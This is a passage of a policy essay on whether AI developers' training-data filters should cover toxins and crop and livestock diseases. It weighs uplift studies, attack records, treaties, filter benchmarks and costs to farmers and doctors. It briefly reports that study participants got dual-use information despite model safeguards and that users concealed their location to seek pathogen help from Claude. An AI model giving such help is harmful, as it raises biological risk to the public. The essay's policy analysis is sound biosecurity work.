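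Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. In one later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the AI group was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

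The trial was too small to settle whether wide filters would prevent much harm. Taken at face value, its result weakens the case for them, because if a model with all its knowledge intact barely helps a novice, removing some of that knowledge can't prevent much harm. But Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, and so few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case for newer models.

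Novices do much better with AI on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work despite the models' safeguards. This weakens the case for relying on those safeguards alone, although the study used models from 2025 and companies have changed their protections since.

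One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that novices lacked practical skill, which a text filter can't affect. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found in November that this was only part of the explanation. The team, from SecureBio and the policy research organisation RAND, reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. On one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded, which suggested that the hands-on work was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had chosen both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 percent.

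The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The novices therefore lacked some correct knowledge, which newer models are better able to supply. An earlier SecureBio article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), warned biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory.

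The reanalysis makes safeguards look more necessary than the original trial did, but it doesn't favour training-data filters over classifiers on a deployed model, since either could keep good advice from a novice. It also doesn't help much in deciding which threats the filters should cover, because the trial's tasks represented work with viruses. Neither the trial's small effect nor the later explanation can show how much a model would help someone with a toxin or a crop disease.

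## Whether toxins, which do not spread, belong in the filter

There is little direct evidence on how much AI would help someone carry out a toxin attack, so the debate relies more on past attacks. People who want toxins in the filter can point out that poisons such as ricin often appear in terrorist plots. Those who would leave them out reply that these plots have rarely hurt many people, and that toxins can't spread from person to person.

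### Toxins in the record of attacks

Biological attacks of any kind are rare. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* counts 38 among the more than 200,000 terrorist events recorded between 1970 and 2019. Researchers who want a larger sample also count plots, threats and failed attempts. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) does this for ideologically motivated people and groups, leaving out governments and ordinary criminals. *Ricin Letters Mailed to President and Senator* (Pinson, Johns and Ackerman, 2013) covers a shorter period. *Chemical and Biological Terrorist Attacks Identified through the Global Terrorism Database* (Vakkalanka, Parker Cote and colleagues, 2015) covers only terrorist attacks.

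| Source | Period | Biological incidents | Incidents involving toxins | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin and colleagues | 1990–2020 | 123, including plots and threats | Ricin in 51, botulinum toxin in 13 | 19 across all biological incidents |
| Combating Terrorism Center | Up to 2017 | 107, including plots; agent known in 86 | 53 of the 86 | Not given |
| Pinson and colleagues | 1990–2011 | 74, including plots and threats | Ricin in 21 | None known from ricin |
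| Vakkalanka and colleagues | 1970–2012 | 32 attacks | Not comparable, because ricin counts as chemical | About 9 across all biological attacks |

Toxins account for more than half of the incidents in the two largest datasets. In the data that Tin and colleagues used, ricin and botulinum toxin make up about 52 percent of biological incidents and roughly 70 percent of those with a known agent. The Combating Terrorism Center's figure for incidents with a known agent is 62 percent. The datasets cover many of the same incidents, so they confirm each other less strongly than independent datasets would.

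Biological weapons killed only 19 people in the 31 years that Tin and colleagues studied, while chemical weapons killed 965. They do not report how many of the 19 died from toxins, but if their database includes the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, toxins caused at most 14 deaths. The true number may be lower. *Risk and Benefit Analysis for Gain of Function Research*, a 2015 study cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, and only the anthrax letters had caused any deaths.

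These datasets measure interest in toxins better than they measure attacks. The database behind the largest count records the agent that a person intended to use, so someone who planned to use ricin but never had any adds to ricin's total. Of the 74 incidents that Pinson and colleagues studied, only 26 percent involved the use of an agent, and another 44 percent involved an attempt to acquire one.

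Failed plots can support either side of the argument over filtering toxins. If people keep choosing toxins and failing for lack of knowledge, a model that supplied the knowledge could turn more plots into attacks. If they fail because the police catch them or because they lose interest, removing text from the training data would change little. The totals don't show which explanation is more common.

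Interest in toxins may persist. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases, made public by Anthropic, of people who concealed their country and asked Claude for help enhancing "pathogens or toxins". This is weak evidence about toxins in particular, because the description doesn't separate them from pathogens.

A rough calculation supports leaving toxins out. Recorded biological attacks killed 19 people in 31 years, or about 0.6 a year. If AI made such attacks a hundred times as deadly, they would kill about 61 people a year. Righetti's reviewers expected about 6,000 added deaths a year from epidemics started with the help of a future AI system, if nobody added new safeguards. Toxins would have to become far deadlier than they have ever been in terrorists' hands to approach that figure.

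But this compares the historical record for toxins with a forecast for pandemic viruses. Terrorists have not caused a pandemic either, so judging those viruses by their past use in terrorism would mean not filtering them. One very large toxin attack would also completely change the average, and we can't tell how likely such an attack is from 31 years without one.

### Two treaties and two filters

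Toxins come from living things but act on the body as chemicals do, and international law treats them as both biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits toxin weapons along with weapons made from pathogens. It covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", including those made entirely by chemical means. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including toxins, and lists ricin and saxitoxin in Schedule 1, which carries the treaty's strictest controls.

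Researchers who count attacks have to decide whether toxins are biological or chemical. The database that Tin and colleagues used puts toxins in a separate class because of "contention" over where they belong, and also labels each one as mainly biological or mainly chemical. Tin and colleagues counted ricin as biological, while Vakkalanka and colleagues counted it as chemical but put botulinum toxin with the biological agents. Counting ricin as chemical would remove as many as 51 of the 123 incidents that Tin and colleagues counted as biological.

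An overlap between treaties does no harm, because a government that makes a ricin weapon breaks two agreements instead of one. But if separate teams build the biology and chemistry filters, each may assume the other covers toxins, leaving a gap. A company with only a biology filter may not notice that it misses toxins, since its tests would also be about biology.

WMDP could miss toxins because its biology section is mainly about agents that spread, and its chemistry section doesn't clearly cover what the biology section leaves out. Li and colleagues based the chemistry section on a threat model of chemical weapons and explosives, and sorted its 412 questions by stage of work, with separate groups for general and miscellaneous knowledge. Neither section has a category named for toxins. Individual questions may still concern them, since a category defined by a stage of work could include any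 substance, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

The chemistry section is also of limited use for building a filter. Li and colleagues compiled collections of text to forget and to keep for biology and cybersecurity, but not for chemistry. A developer who wanted to extend a WMDP-based filter to chemical weapons would have test questions but no matching papers to train a classifier on.

A filter built only on WMDP-Bio would cover toxins only where they appear in the biology papers. It might catch an account of an old weapons programme that made both pathogens and toxins, but it would be less likely to catch a paper that treats a toxin purely as a molecule. Removing biology knowledge from a model has also left its chemistry knowledge mostly intact.

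One advantage of Anthropic's experimental filter is that it covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so nobody had to decide which field a toxin belonged to. But Chen and colleagues do not specify how their rules treat toxins, and they measured harmful knowledge with questions from WMDP. A combined filter could recognise toxin weapons well or badly without much effect on its WMDP score. Whichever department wrote the filter, the developer would need some toxin examples in the training labels and some toxin questions in the test.

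### What AI adds

In 2025, AI seemed to have made more technical progress on toxins than on any other biological threat. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, assessed AI-enabled biological tools in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). These tools are models trained on biological data such as protein structures, and the report compared three possible misuses of them.

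| Possible misuse | What the committee thought tools could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Designing biomolecules such as toxins | Design new toxins and redesign existing ones | Harm would probably stay local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Perhaps model a few specific features linked to harm | Too little data, and biology too complex to model well |
| Designing a virus from scratch | Nothing yet | No known dataset suitable for training such a tool |

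The committee also stressed that designing something on a computer doesn't produce it, and that AI did not necessarily make production easier. *From capability uplift to capability governance*, a later article on the report, presents laboratory testing as a major bottleneck. A 2025 study in *Science* found that the software used to screen DNA orders needed updating to recognise some proteins that AI had redesigned.

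The committee found that AI could already help to design toxins, but that the harm would be local. The first finding can fairly be cited for including toxins in the filter, and the second for leaving them out. The first gives a reason to pay attention to toxins even though they do not spread, because AI seemed to add to the danger from toxins but not to the danger of a virus designed from scratch.

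That contrast has since weakened. In August 2026, Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reported that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used AI to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Their two models, trained on the genomes of more than two million such viruses, produced nearly 300 candidates, 16 of which worked in the laboratory.

The experiment makes only part of the committee's assessment outdated. AI tools can now generate a complete genome for a working virus, and there was enough data to train them. But the scientists used a natural virus as a template, and viruses that infect bacteria don't infect people. Kaelber, who works on AI and bioengineering, wrote two months later that AI tools still could not invent novel viruses "from whole cloth".

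The scientists had also excluded viruses that can infect and kill people from the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, whose commentary Kovac quotes, called this commendable but said that further training on pathogen data could partly undo it. They considered it an open question how easily and how completely this could be done. The result makes viruses look more urgent relative to toxins than they did in the Academies' report.

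Neither finding is about the kind of model that a text filter changes. A tool that designs proteins learns from sequences and structures, so removing toxicology papers from a chatbot's training data doesn't make the tool less capable. Filtering the chatbot could matter only if people used it to operate the tool.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether that was realistic. The RAND team gave seven leading language models access to software and asked them to choose biological tools and perform simple tasks with two of them. Many models scored around 80 percent on questions about which tool performed which function. They did worse when questions described a realistic research scenario, and most could not operate the tools with perfect consistency.

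The failures were often errors in working without supervision or handling data, and adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably improve the results. This suggests that the models often lacked something other than biological knowledge. If so, removing text about toxins might not make them much worse at operating such tools. This inference is tentative because none of the tasks involved a toxin; they used viral proteins and a harmless fluorescent protein.

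Models whose weights are not public often did not answer questions about risky subjects, either because they refused or because a separate content filter intervened. This gives some support for leaving toxin text in the training data and relying on later safeguards, at least for models that a company controls.

Most of the toxins in recorded attacks, however, are known ones, and a person can ask a chatbot about a known toxin such as ricin without using a design tool. The Academies' finding has little bearing on that case. The case for filtering known toxins depends on how much a language model's knowledge adds to what a person could find and use without it, and there is much less evidence on this for toxins than for viruses.

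### Who else needs text about toxins

Most people who write and read about toxins are trying to keep them out of food, detect them in water or treat patients. The Australia Group's list has 22 toxin entries, and 16 of them are known contaminants of food or water.

| Kind of toxin | Entries on the Australia Group list | Examples | People who need the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mould toxins | 4 | Aflatoxins, T-2 toxin | Grain and animal-feed inspectors |
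| Marine toxins found in seafood | 6 | Saxitoxin, brevetoxins | Shellfish monitoring laboratories, fisheries officials |
| Toxins from freshwater blooms | 2 | Microcystins, nodularins | Water companies, lake managers |
| Bacterial toxins | 4 | Botulinum neurotoxins, Shiga toxins | Doctors, investigators of food poisoning |
| Plant toxins | 5 | Ricin, abrin | Poison centres, cancer researchers |
| Cone snail toxins | 1 | Conotoxins | Researchers who study pain |

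Saxitoxin is listed in the strictest schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it is also one of the poisons that cause paralytic shellfish poisoning. Officials test shellfish for it and close harvesting areas when levels are too high. A filter that removed every document containing the word "saxitoxin" would remove test results, closure notices and advice for people who gather mussels, but very little about weapons.

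Text on poison treatment is harder to separate from weapons text because it often discusses deliberate attacks. *Ricin poisoning*, a review of research from 1950 to 2005, gives recommendations to clinicians and public health officials who might face a deliberate release. Its abstract describes the poison as a potential weapon, so a classifier trained to recognise weapons text could easily flag it. Doctors and poison centres would want a model to know this literature, since few of them have ever treated a case.

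Doctors also use toxins as treatments. They inject botulinum toxin for muscle spasms and chronic migraine, and cosmetic clinics use it to reduce wrinkles. The Australia Group exempts botulinum and conotoxin medicines from its controls only if they are designed for medical use, packaged for distribution and authorised by a government. Its controls also exclude immunotoxins, which join a toxin to an antibody so that it attacks chosen cells, usually in cancer research. For one species of bacterium, the Group controls only the strains that make a particular toxin, so laboratories can freely exchange other strains for food testing and quality control.

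Export officials can apply these exemptions because they can check whether a vial is packaged as a licensed medicine. Text is much harder to classify, since a paper on how a medicine works may also explain how the toxin harms the body. A developer could still follow the principle by labelling papers on licensed medicines, diagnosis and food testing as text to keep.

Those labels would matter more than the list of toxins. Replacing the removed text with general biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did, wouldn't teach a model how to recognise shellfish poisoning. Chen and colleagues compared their filters and found that an overly aggressive one mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, both of which toxicology draws on.

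A narrow toxin filter might avoid most of this damage. Documents on shellfish monitoring and patient care mainly cover detection and treatment, while developers would be concerned about text on turning a toxin into a weapon. A trained classifier should distinguish most of these documents. The hard cases would be in laboratory science that serves both purposes, and no public experiment has measured how many such cases exist for toxins or how often a filter would misclassify them.

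### What each view would remove

Under the pandemic view, toxin text stays in the training data, even in the version that covers animal and plant epidemics, because no toxin can sustain its own spread. The filter would still remove a few documents that discuss toxins, such as histories of weapons programmes that worked on both viruses and toxins, but a developer who took this view would consider their loss incidental.

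People who want to cover every severe threat would remove text that could help someone make or use a toxin weapon capable of causing mass casualties, but would have no reason to remove advice on aflatoxins in peanuts or on treating botulism. Their filter would need the most careful labelling, because the decision to remove a document would depend on what it would help someone do.

A developer who followed control lists would start with the nine toxins on the US list or the 22 on the Australia Group's. A filter that removed every document naming a listed toxin would be the worst of the four options for food safety. Copying the lists' exemptions for medicines would help, but those exemptions don't cover most writing on shellfish, grain or drinking water. The Academies' committee thought AI could help create new toxins, and the lists would miss a newly designed toxin unless it counted as a version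 of a listed one.

People who prefer safeguards added after training would leave all the toxin literature in the training data. A company could let its model explain a shellfish closure but block requests for help with a weapon, as Anthropic did when it loosened its biology safeguards but kept dual-use toxicology blocked. This seems better for a model that runs on a company's own servers, because toxins have caused few deaths and many people use the literature.

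The developer of an open-weight model has a better case for filtering text on toxins, because it can't rely on blocking requests. Even then, the evidence supports removing a small category of text about toxin weapons much more than it supports removing toxicology. A developer that already filters text on chemical and biological weapons could add this category fairly cheaply, if experts label enough medical and food-safety documents for the classifier to learn what to keep.

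## Whether economic damage from crop and livestock disease counts

Most crop diseases and many of the worst livestock diseases can't infect people. In a rich country, an attack using one of them would mostly do economic damage, so whether a developer should filter text about them depends on how much that damage matters. The main argument for filtering is that natural outbreaks have caused enormous losses. But deliberate attacks on farming have been rare and small, and farmers and vets rely on much of the text that a filter might remove.

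### What natural outbreaks cost

Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 is the usual example. According to Donachie's *From Fiction to Reality* (2025), it began when a farmer illegally fed untreated waste to pigs and did not report that they were ill. The disease spread across more than 2,000 farms, the government had more than six million animals slaughtered, and the economy lost over £8 billion. Testimony from a September 2025 hearing, published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism* (2026), gives 9,000 farms and more than four million animals. The two sets of figures probably cover different things. For example, one may include only infected farms and the other all farms that lost animals.

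The hearing record also contains several estimates for the United States. The American Phytopathological Society's *FAQ*, written by plant disease specialists, gives the losses from Fusarium head blight, a fungal disease of wheat and barley that caused a series of US epidemics in the 1990s.

| Disease | Place and period | Loss | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-and-mouth disease | Britain, 2001 | Over £8 billion | Actual outbreak | Donachie |
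| Foot-and-mouth disease | Kansas | $36 million to $945 million | Three scenarios modelled in 2007 | House Committee on Homeland Security |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | United States | Up to $60 billion | Projection from the British epidemic | House Committee on Homeland Security |
| African swine fever | United States | $15 billion in two years, perhaps $50 billion in the long term | Projection | House Committee on Homeland Security |
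| Fusarium head blight | United States, since the 1990s | Over $3 billion | Actual crop losses | American Phytopathological Society |

The largest figures are for outbreaks that have not happened, and even the figures for real losses are uncertain. Allen's *What is Fusarium graminearum?* puts the cost of the head blight fungus to wheat and barley farmers at more than $1 billion a year. That is hard to reconcile with a figure of $3 billion over three decades, unless the annual figure includes other countries or other costs.

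These totals also mix several kinds of loss. The direct losses are the dead animals, the ruined crops and the cost of stopping the disease. The British total also includes compensation to farmers, which moves part of the loss to taxpayers, and a sharp fall in tourism, which is not a farm loss. In the Kansas scenarios, an outbreak starting on a small cattle farm cost the state $36 million, and one involving five large feedlots cost $945 million. Even if the whole $945 million counted as property damage, it would fall just short of the $1 billion threshold in California's and New York's AI laws, although adjusting for inflation since 2007 would put it over.

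Trade losses can be much larger than the direct damage from an outbreak, because importing countries may refuse shipments from anywhere in the affected country. These losses depend heavily on how governments and buyers react. In May 2025, a Missouri radio station's website carried a false report of New World screwworm, a livestock parasite, for five minutes. Marty Vanier, who directs the National Agricultural Biosecurity Center at Kansas State University, testified that the report affected the cattle futures market by $250,000 to $500,000. That sum is trivial for the industry, but the report had this effect without any animal being ill. Removing biology papers from a model's training data does not prevent losses of this kind.

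Damage to the food supply affects consumers as well as farmers. Asha George of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense told the House Committee on Homeland Security that recent avian influenza outbreaks in the United States hit both dairy farms and poultry producers and raised the price of eggs and dairy products. Americans did not go hungry as a result.

### When a crop failure costs lives

Potato blight led to about a million deaths in Ireland in the 1840s, among poor people who depended on one crop. A crop disease can therefore kill on the scale of a serious human epidemic, but only if people can't replace the food or afford what remains.

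In a 2025 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, James Stack, a plant pathologist at Kansas State University, defined a catastrophic loss as one that removes 30 percent of the calories a country consumes. That is about the difference between the calories that keep an adult healthy and the level that leaves them deprived of food. Stack describes the measure as arbitrary and does not estimate deaths, but it helps show which countries are at risk.

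Suppose a disease destroys half of a country's main crop and nothing replaces it. If the crop supplies 20 percent of the country's calories, it loses 10 percent of them; if the crop supplies 60 percent, it loses 30 percent and reaches Stack's threshold. Imports that replaced two-thirds of the missing food would cut the 30 percent loss to 10 percent. The United States grows several staple crops and exports a lot of food, so a single crop disease is very unlikely to cause starvation there. George accepted at the hearing that Americans might switch from wheat to corn, but argued that empty bread shelves would still have the emotional effect that terrorists want.

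Poor countries that import their food are more exposed. In 2008, when biofuel production, oil prices and demand for maize all pushed up the price of grain, food riots broke out in more than 35 countries, and Haiti's prime minister lost office. Stack also thinks food prices helped to set off the Arab Spring. Plant disease caused neither crisis, and both had other political causes, so they are evidence of what expensive food can do, not of what an attack on crops would do. Still, a disease that damaged a large exporter's harvest could do its worst harm abroad, which a developer would miss if it counted only deaths in its own country.

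Stack also objects to looking for one catastrophic organism. Five diseases that each remove 6 percent of a country's calories do as much harm as one that removes 30 percent, and Stack expects crop damage to come from many pathogen introductions over time. If that is right, a filter that covers only a few notorious crop diseases will miss most of the danger, while covering every crop disease will remove most of plant pathology from the training data. But most of these introductions arrive through trade and weather, and no filter would stop them.

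Economic losses alone can be large enough to matter, whatever happens to the food supply. Righetti valued the extra deaths from AI-assisted epidemics at a rate that works out to about $8 million each. At that rate, a $60 billion foot-and-mouth outbreak would be as bad as about 7,200 deaths, and $15 billion in losses from African swine fever as bad as 1,800. These comparisons favor filtering, because they use high projections and ignore gains to farmers elsewhere who sell more when a competitor loses its markets. Some people reject any exchange rate between money and lives, but a developer who accepts one can't dismiss the worst agricultural outbreaks as minor, though they fall far short of a severe pandemic.

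### The record of attacks on farming

Governments have done most of the serious work on weapons against agriculture. According to Stack, many countries, including the United States, had programmes that used plant pathogens before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. George testified that foreign powers had developed agents to attack American farming in both world wars. Iraq developed and tested a wheat disease for use against Iranian crops in the 1980s. Countries have also accused one another of secret attacks they could not prove, as the United States and Cuba did for decades.

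Very few attacks on agriculture by non-state groups are on record. Vanier's written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security gives three examples of non-state attacks, but two of them, the Rajneeshee group's attack in Oregon and the 2001 anthrax letters, were aimed at people. The third did target farming, but with a poison rather than an infectious disease: in 1952, members of Kenya's Mau Mau movement poisoned 33 cattle at a British mission station. Stack says there is also documented evidence that al-Qaeda planned to use plant pathogens against crops, but in none of these cases did a terrorist group start an epidemic on farms.

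One view is that people exaggerate the threat. Even Vanier, who takes it seriously, told the hearing that "Mother Nature is the most accomplished terrorist". *Hitting America's Soft Underbelly*, an older RAND study, asked why terrorists had not yet adopted attacks on agriculture as a method. Stack answers that most terrorists want something immediate and shocking, such as a bomb on a bus, while crop disease is slow and depends on the weather. Most organisms that arrive in a new place also die out.

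However, attacks may be rare in the record partly because they are hard to recognise. Stack runs a yearly exercise in which four teams investigate an imagined crop outbreak, based on a real event, and decide whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate. In ten years, only two teams have concluded that it was deliberate. George told the hearing that there is probably more illicit activity than anyone realises, because the country has no national system for tracing such cases. Donachie, who works on biological threats at the World Organisation for Animal Health, calls the danger "not a matter of if but when" and argues that the small number of documented cases leads governments to neglect it.

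American spending fits this second reading. In fiscal year 2022, the Department of Agriculture spent $700 million on biodefense, while the Department of Health and Human Services spent $8.4 billion. In 2025, the national stockpile of veterinary supplies received $6.5 million, and the one for human medicine received $980 million. Some of that difference is reasonable because human lives matter more than livestock, but that alone can't easily explain a ratio of about 150 to 1 between the stockpiles.

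Both readings could be partly right. The country may spend too little on preparing for animal and plant disease, most of which will be natural, while terrorists remain largely uninterested in causing it. In that case, more laboratories and vaccines would be a good investment, but there would be much less reason to filter a language model's training data. Some attacks may have gone undetected, which is a reason for caution, but we can't use that possibility to estimate how many attacks a filter would prevent.

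### The Fusarium smuggling case

In June 2025 federal prosecutors in Detroit charged two Chinese scientists, Yunqing Jian and Zunyong Liu, with conspiracy, smuggling, false statements and visa fraud. Customs officers at Detroit's airport had caught Liu in 2024 with samples of *Fusarium graminearum*, the fungus that causes head blight. He lied at first, then admitted bringing them in for research at the University of Michigan laboratory where his girlfriend, Jian, worked. The Department of Justice's press release, *Chinese Nationals Charged with Conspiracy and Smuggling a Dangerous Biological Pathogen*, said that scientific literature classifies the fungus as "a potential agroterrorism weapon", and headlines repeated the phrase. Prosecutors also alleged that Jian had received Chinese government funding and that her devices held evidence of loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party. On one of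 Liu's phones, officers found an article about "plant-pathogen warfare" that named the fungus (Fortune, 2025).

Plant pathologists were much less alarmed. "It's everywhere," Damon Smith of the University of Wisconsin told DTN (2025), a farm news service. *What to know about Fusarium graminearum* (Jacobo, 2025) quotes Caitlyn Allen, a retired professor of plant pathology, as saying that the fungus had been in the United States for at least 125 years and was not on the Department of Agriculture's list of potential agroterrorism agents. Harold Kistler, a former researcher at the department, said in CBS News' *Fungus in "agroterrorism" arrest already widely prevalent in U.S., researcher says* that the fungus probably originated in North America and spread around the world with American grain. Kistler had published research with both defendants on ways to reduce the disease.

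Jian pleaded guilty in November 2025 to smuggling and making false statements, and prosecutors dropped the conspiracy charge, according to Michigan Public's *Chinese scientist pleads guilty in US smuggling case* (2025). Prosecutors asked for two years in prison, four times the maximum under the sentencing guidelines. The judge called the case "very strange" and sentenced Jian to the five months she had already served, after which she was to leave the country. The prosecutor told the court, "I don't have evidence that she had evil intent," but added that there was no evidence of good intentions either. An expert for the defence saw no risk to farmers and no attempt to create a more harmful strain. According to the defence, Jian wanted to avoid the delay of obtaining the material properly and to help Liu find better ways to fight the disease (Neeley, 2025, *Chinese National Admits to Smuggling*).

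Neeley also says that Liu was still in American custody, but Michigan Public reports that Liu was in China and unlikely to return. US Customs and Border Protection later told Congress that one defendant was removed from the country and the other convicted, which fits better with Michigan Public's account.

After this outcome, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced for Smuggling* still called the conviction a small but important measure against "secret biological threats from China".

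The smuggling still posed a risk. The American Phytopathological Society explains that foreign strains may produce different or more potent toxins, which is why researchers need a federal permit to import them even though the species is already common. It considers new strains a smaller risk than losing control of the ones already present, and says the greatest threat would be losing the research that helps farmers.

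Animal diseases already present in the United States can also worry security officials. When a congressman asked witnesses at the 2025 hearing to name the biggest agroterrorism threat, George chose the deliberate use of such a disease. One of her examples was brucellosis, whose bacteria the government had removed from the select agent list eight months earlier.

An agent can be absent from the control lists and common in American fields, yet require import permits and be a possible weapon according to federal prosecutors. A filter based on the lists would keep documents about the fungus, while one based on the prosecutors' description might remove decades of work on protecting wheat. Whether the species is dangerous depends on the strain and on what someone plans to do with it, so it would make more sense for a filter's designer to ask whether a document helps someone make the disease worse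 or helps a grower control it.

### What Congress and RAND heard about AI

The smuggling case came up in both congressional hearings on agroterrorism. The subcommittee's chairman opened the first hearing, in September 2025, with it. The four witnesses spoke mostly about disease detection, funding, foreign ownership of farmland and cyberattacks. George mentioned "AI combined with bio" as a new threat but did not elaborate. Daniel Wims, the president of Alabama A&M University, said agricultural scientists should use AI more. When the witnesses named their biggest threats, their answers included open water supplies, a shortage of farm vets, weak analysis of infrastructure, and complacency, but not AI.

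Grant (2026) made a stronger claim at the second hearing, in February 2026. Speaking for the Department of Homeland Security, Grant said in *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism* that advances in biotechnology and AI "have made it easier for state and non-state actors" to develop and use agents that could devastate crops and livestock. The written statement may rest on classified work, but it offers no test, case or estimate in support, so it gives developers nothing to measure a filter against.

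The Department of Agriculture's own security director, in testimony published alongside Grant's, instead asked Congress not to "over-index on just 'biothreats'". Farming also depends on seed supplies, satellite navigation, harvest labour, refrigerated storage, ports and accurate market information, among other things, and a failure in any of these could cause disaster in rural areas. Bean (2026), in *America's Farms Are a Front in the New Cold War*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, treats both hearings as proof that Washington has neglected a contest with China over food. But Bean concedes that the smuggled fungus is endemic in American wheat and that the harder problems are systemic. A filter for biological text would address only a small part of the threat that these officials and advocates describe.

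RAND's study of the Midwest, *Agricultural Security Considerations for the U.S. Corn Belt* (Hoard, Williams and Luckey, 2026), is equally broad, covering drought, supply chains and policy as well as pests and disease. It recommends faster detection, funding to speed development of crop sensors for use in the field, better ways to trace an attack, and emergency communications that reach farmers. The recommendations include AI as a tool for screening goods at the border.

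The lack of attention to misuse may reflect a gap in the research rather than a low risk. *Food Security as National Security*, from the University of Virginia's National Security Policy Center, says writing on agroterrorism is "woefully behind" on AI. It lists AI's use in synthetic biology and in misinformation about food as the two threats becoming most pressing. Stack, in the interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, calls AI "a very big deal" because people no longer need to know how to code to get a program written, but also expects it to help officials choose a response to an unfamiliar disease. These are informed opinions, but there is no agricultural trial, like the laboratory trial on virology, that could test them.

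### What farmers and vets would lose

The American Phytopathological Society advises farmers to manage head blight by planting partly resistant varieties, not sowing wheat after corn, and spraying fungicide while the crop is flowering and most vulnerable. Farmers also use forecasting tools to see when the weather favours the disease, and buyers test grain for the fungus's toxins and reject loads that contain too much. These methods come from research on how the fungus infects plants and spreads. A filter aimed at "potential agroterrorism weapons" could easily remove that research.

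Knowledge matters just as much for livestock. Vanier told the House Committee on Homeland Security that responders must identify a disease, then locate it, then control it. The first step depends on vets in the field who can tell a disease they may never have seen from common ones that look similar. Cris Young of Auburn University, another witness, said rural America has too few of these vets. A 2023 survey of 155 county emergency agencies in 31 states found that nearly half had fewer than five employees, and that counties wanted better access to experts. A chatbot could help an overstretched vet or county official decide when to ask for a laboratory test, though it can't replace the test.

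Extension services, the university programmes that bring research to farmers, do much of the teaching. Wims said that small producers in particular have not been trained to recognise threats. Other countries have even less capacity. According to Donachie, only 40 percent of the members of the World Organisation for Animal Health meet its minimum standard for emergency preparedness. Donachie also found that 32 pathogens are on both the organisation's disease list and the Australia Group's export control list. A list-based filter would therefore often target the animal diseases that vets most need to recognise.

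A simple comparison shows what a filter would have to achieve. Vanier testified that an outbreak has the same consequences whether it is deliberate, accidental or natural, so suppose each one costs the same amount, *L*. A filter lowers the yearly chance of an attack by *d*. It also removes knowledge that would have helped contain other outbreaks, which happen with yearly probability *q*, and makes each of them more expensive by a fraction *s*. The filter does more good than harm only if

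*d* × *L* > *q* × *s* × *L*, or *d* > *q* × *s*

The enormous costs of foot-and-mouth disease make the filtering decision important, but they don't favour either side, because they raise the cost of a slow response to a natural outbreak as much as the cost of an attack.

With invented numbers, if a natural outbreak has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and the missing knowledge makes it 1 percent more expensive, the filter must cut the yearly chance of an attack by more than 1 in 10,000. If that chance was 1 in 1,000, the filter must prevent more than a tenth of attacks. That is possible if attackers depend heavily on information from a model, and unlikely if they can look up the same papers or lack practical skill. The comparison also leaves out diseases that farmers face every year. Head blight has cost American growers about $100 million a year on average, so worse advice that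 raised those losses by 1 percent would cost them another $1 million a year.

If a filter removed very little useful text, *s* would be close to zero, and even a small reduction in attacks would justify the filter. This favours removing documents about attacking farms or deliberately making a plant or animal disease worse, and keeping those about symptoms, diagnosis, forecasting and control. As with toxins, the case for filtering is stronger for open-weight models.

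Papers on fungicide resistance would be among the harder ones to sort. Growers rely on fungicides because wheat has no complete natural resistance to head blight, and scientists have worried that mutations could make the chemicals less effective, according to CBS News. Farmers need to know when a fungicide has stopped working, and researchers need to understand why. But the US research policy of July 2026 counts resistance to agriculturally useful treatments among its dangerous outcomes, so a classifier trained on that policy could also flag this useful research. A developer would need plant pathologists to label enough papers for the classifier to distinguish warnings to growers from work that would make fungicides fail.

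## Whether text on animal viruses can be separated from text on human ones

Foot-and-mouth disease almost never infects people, so a developer can treat it as a purely agricultural threat. Many other animal diseases are harder to classify. *Virus Field Research* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office report to Congress, cites researchers' estimate that 75 percent of emerging infectious diseases come from animals. The 2002 SARS and 2012 MERS outbreaks both began when people came into contact with infected animals. Even a developer who wants to filter only text on pathogens that could cause a pandemic therefore has to decide whether to filter papers about bats and poultry.

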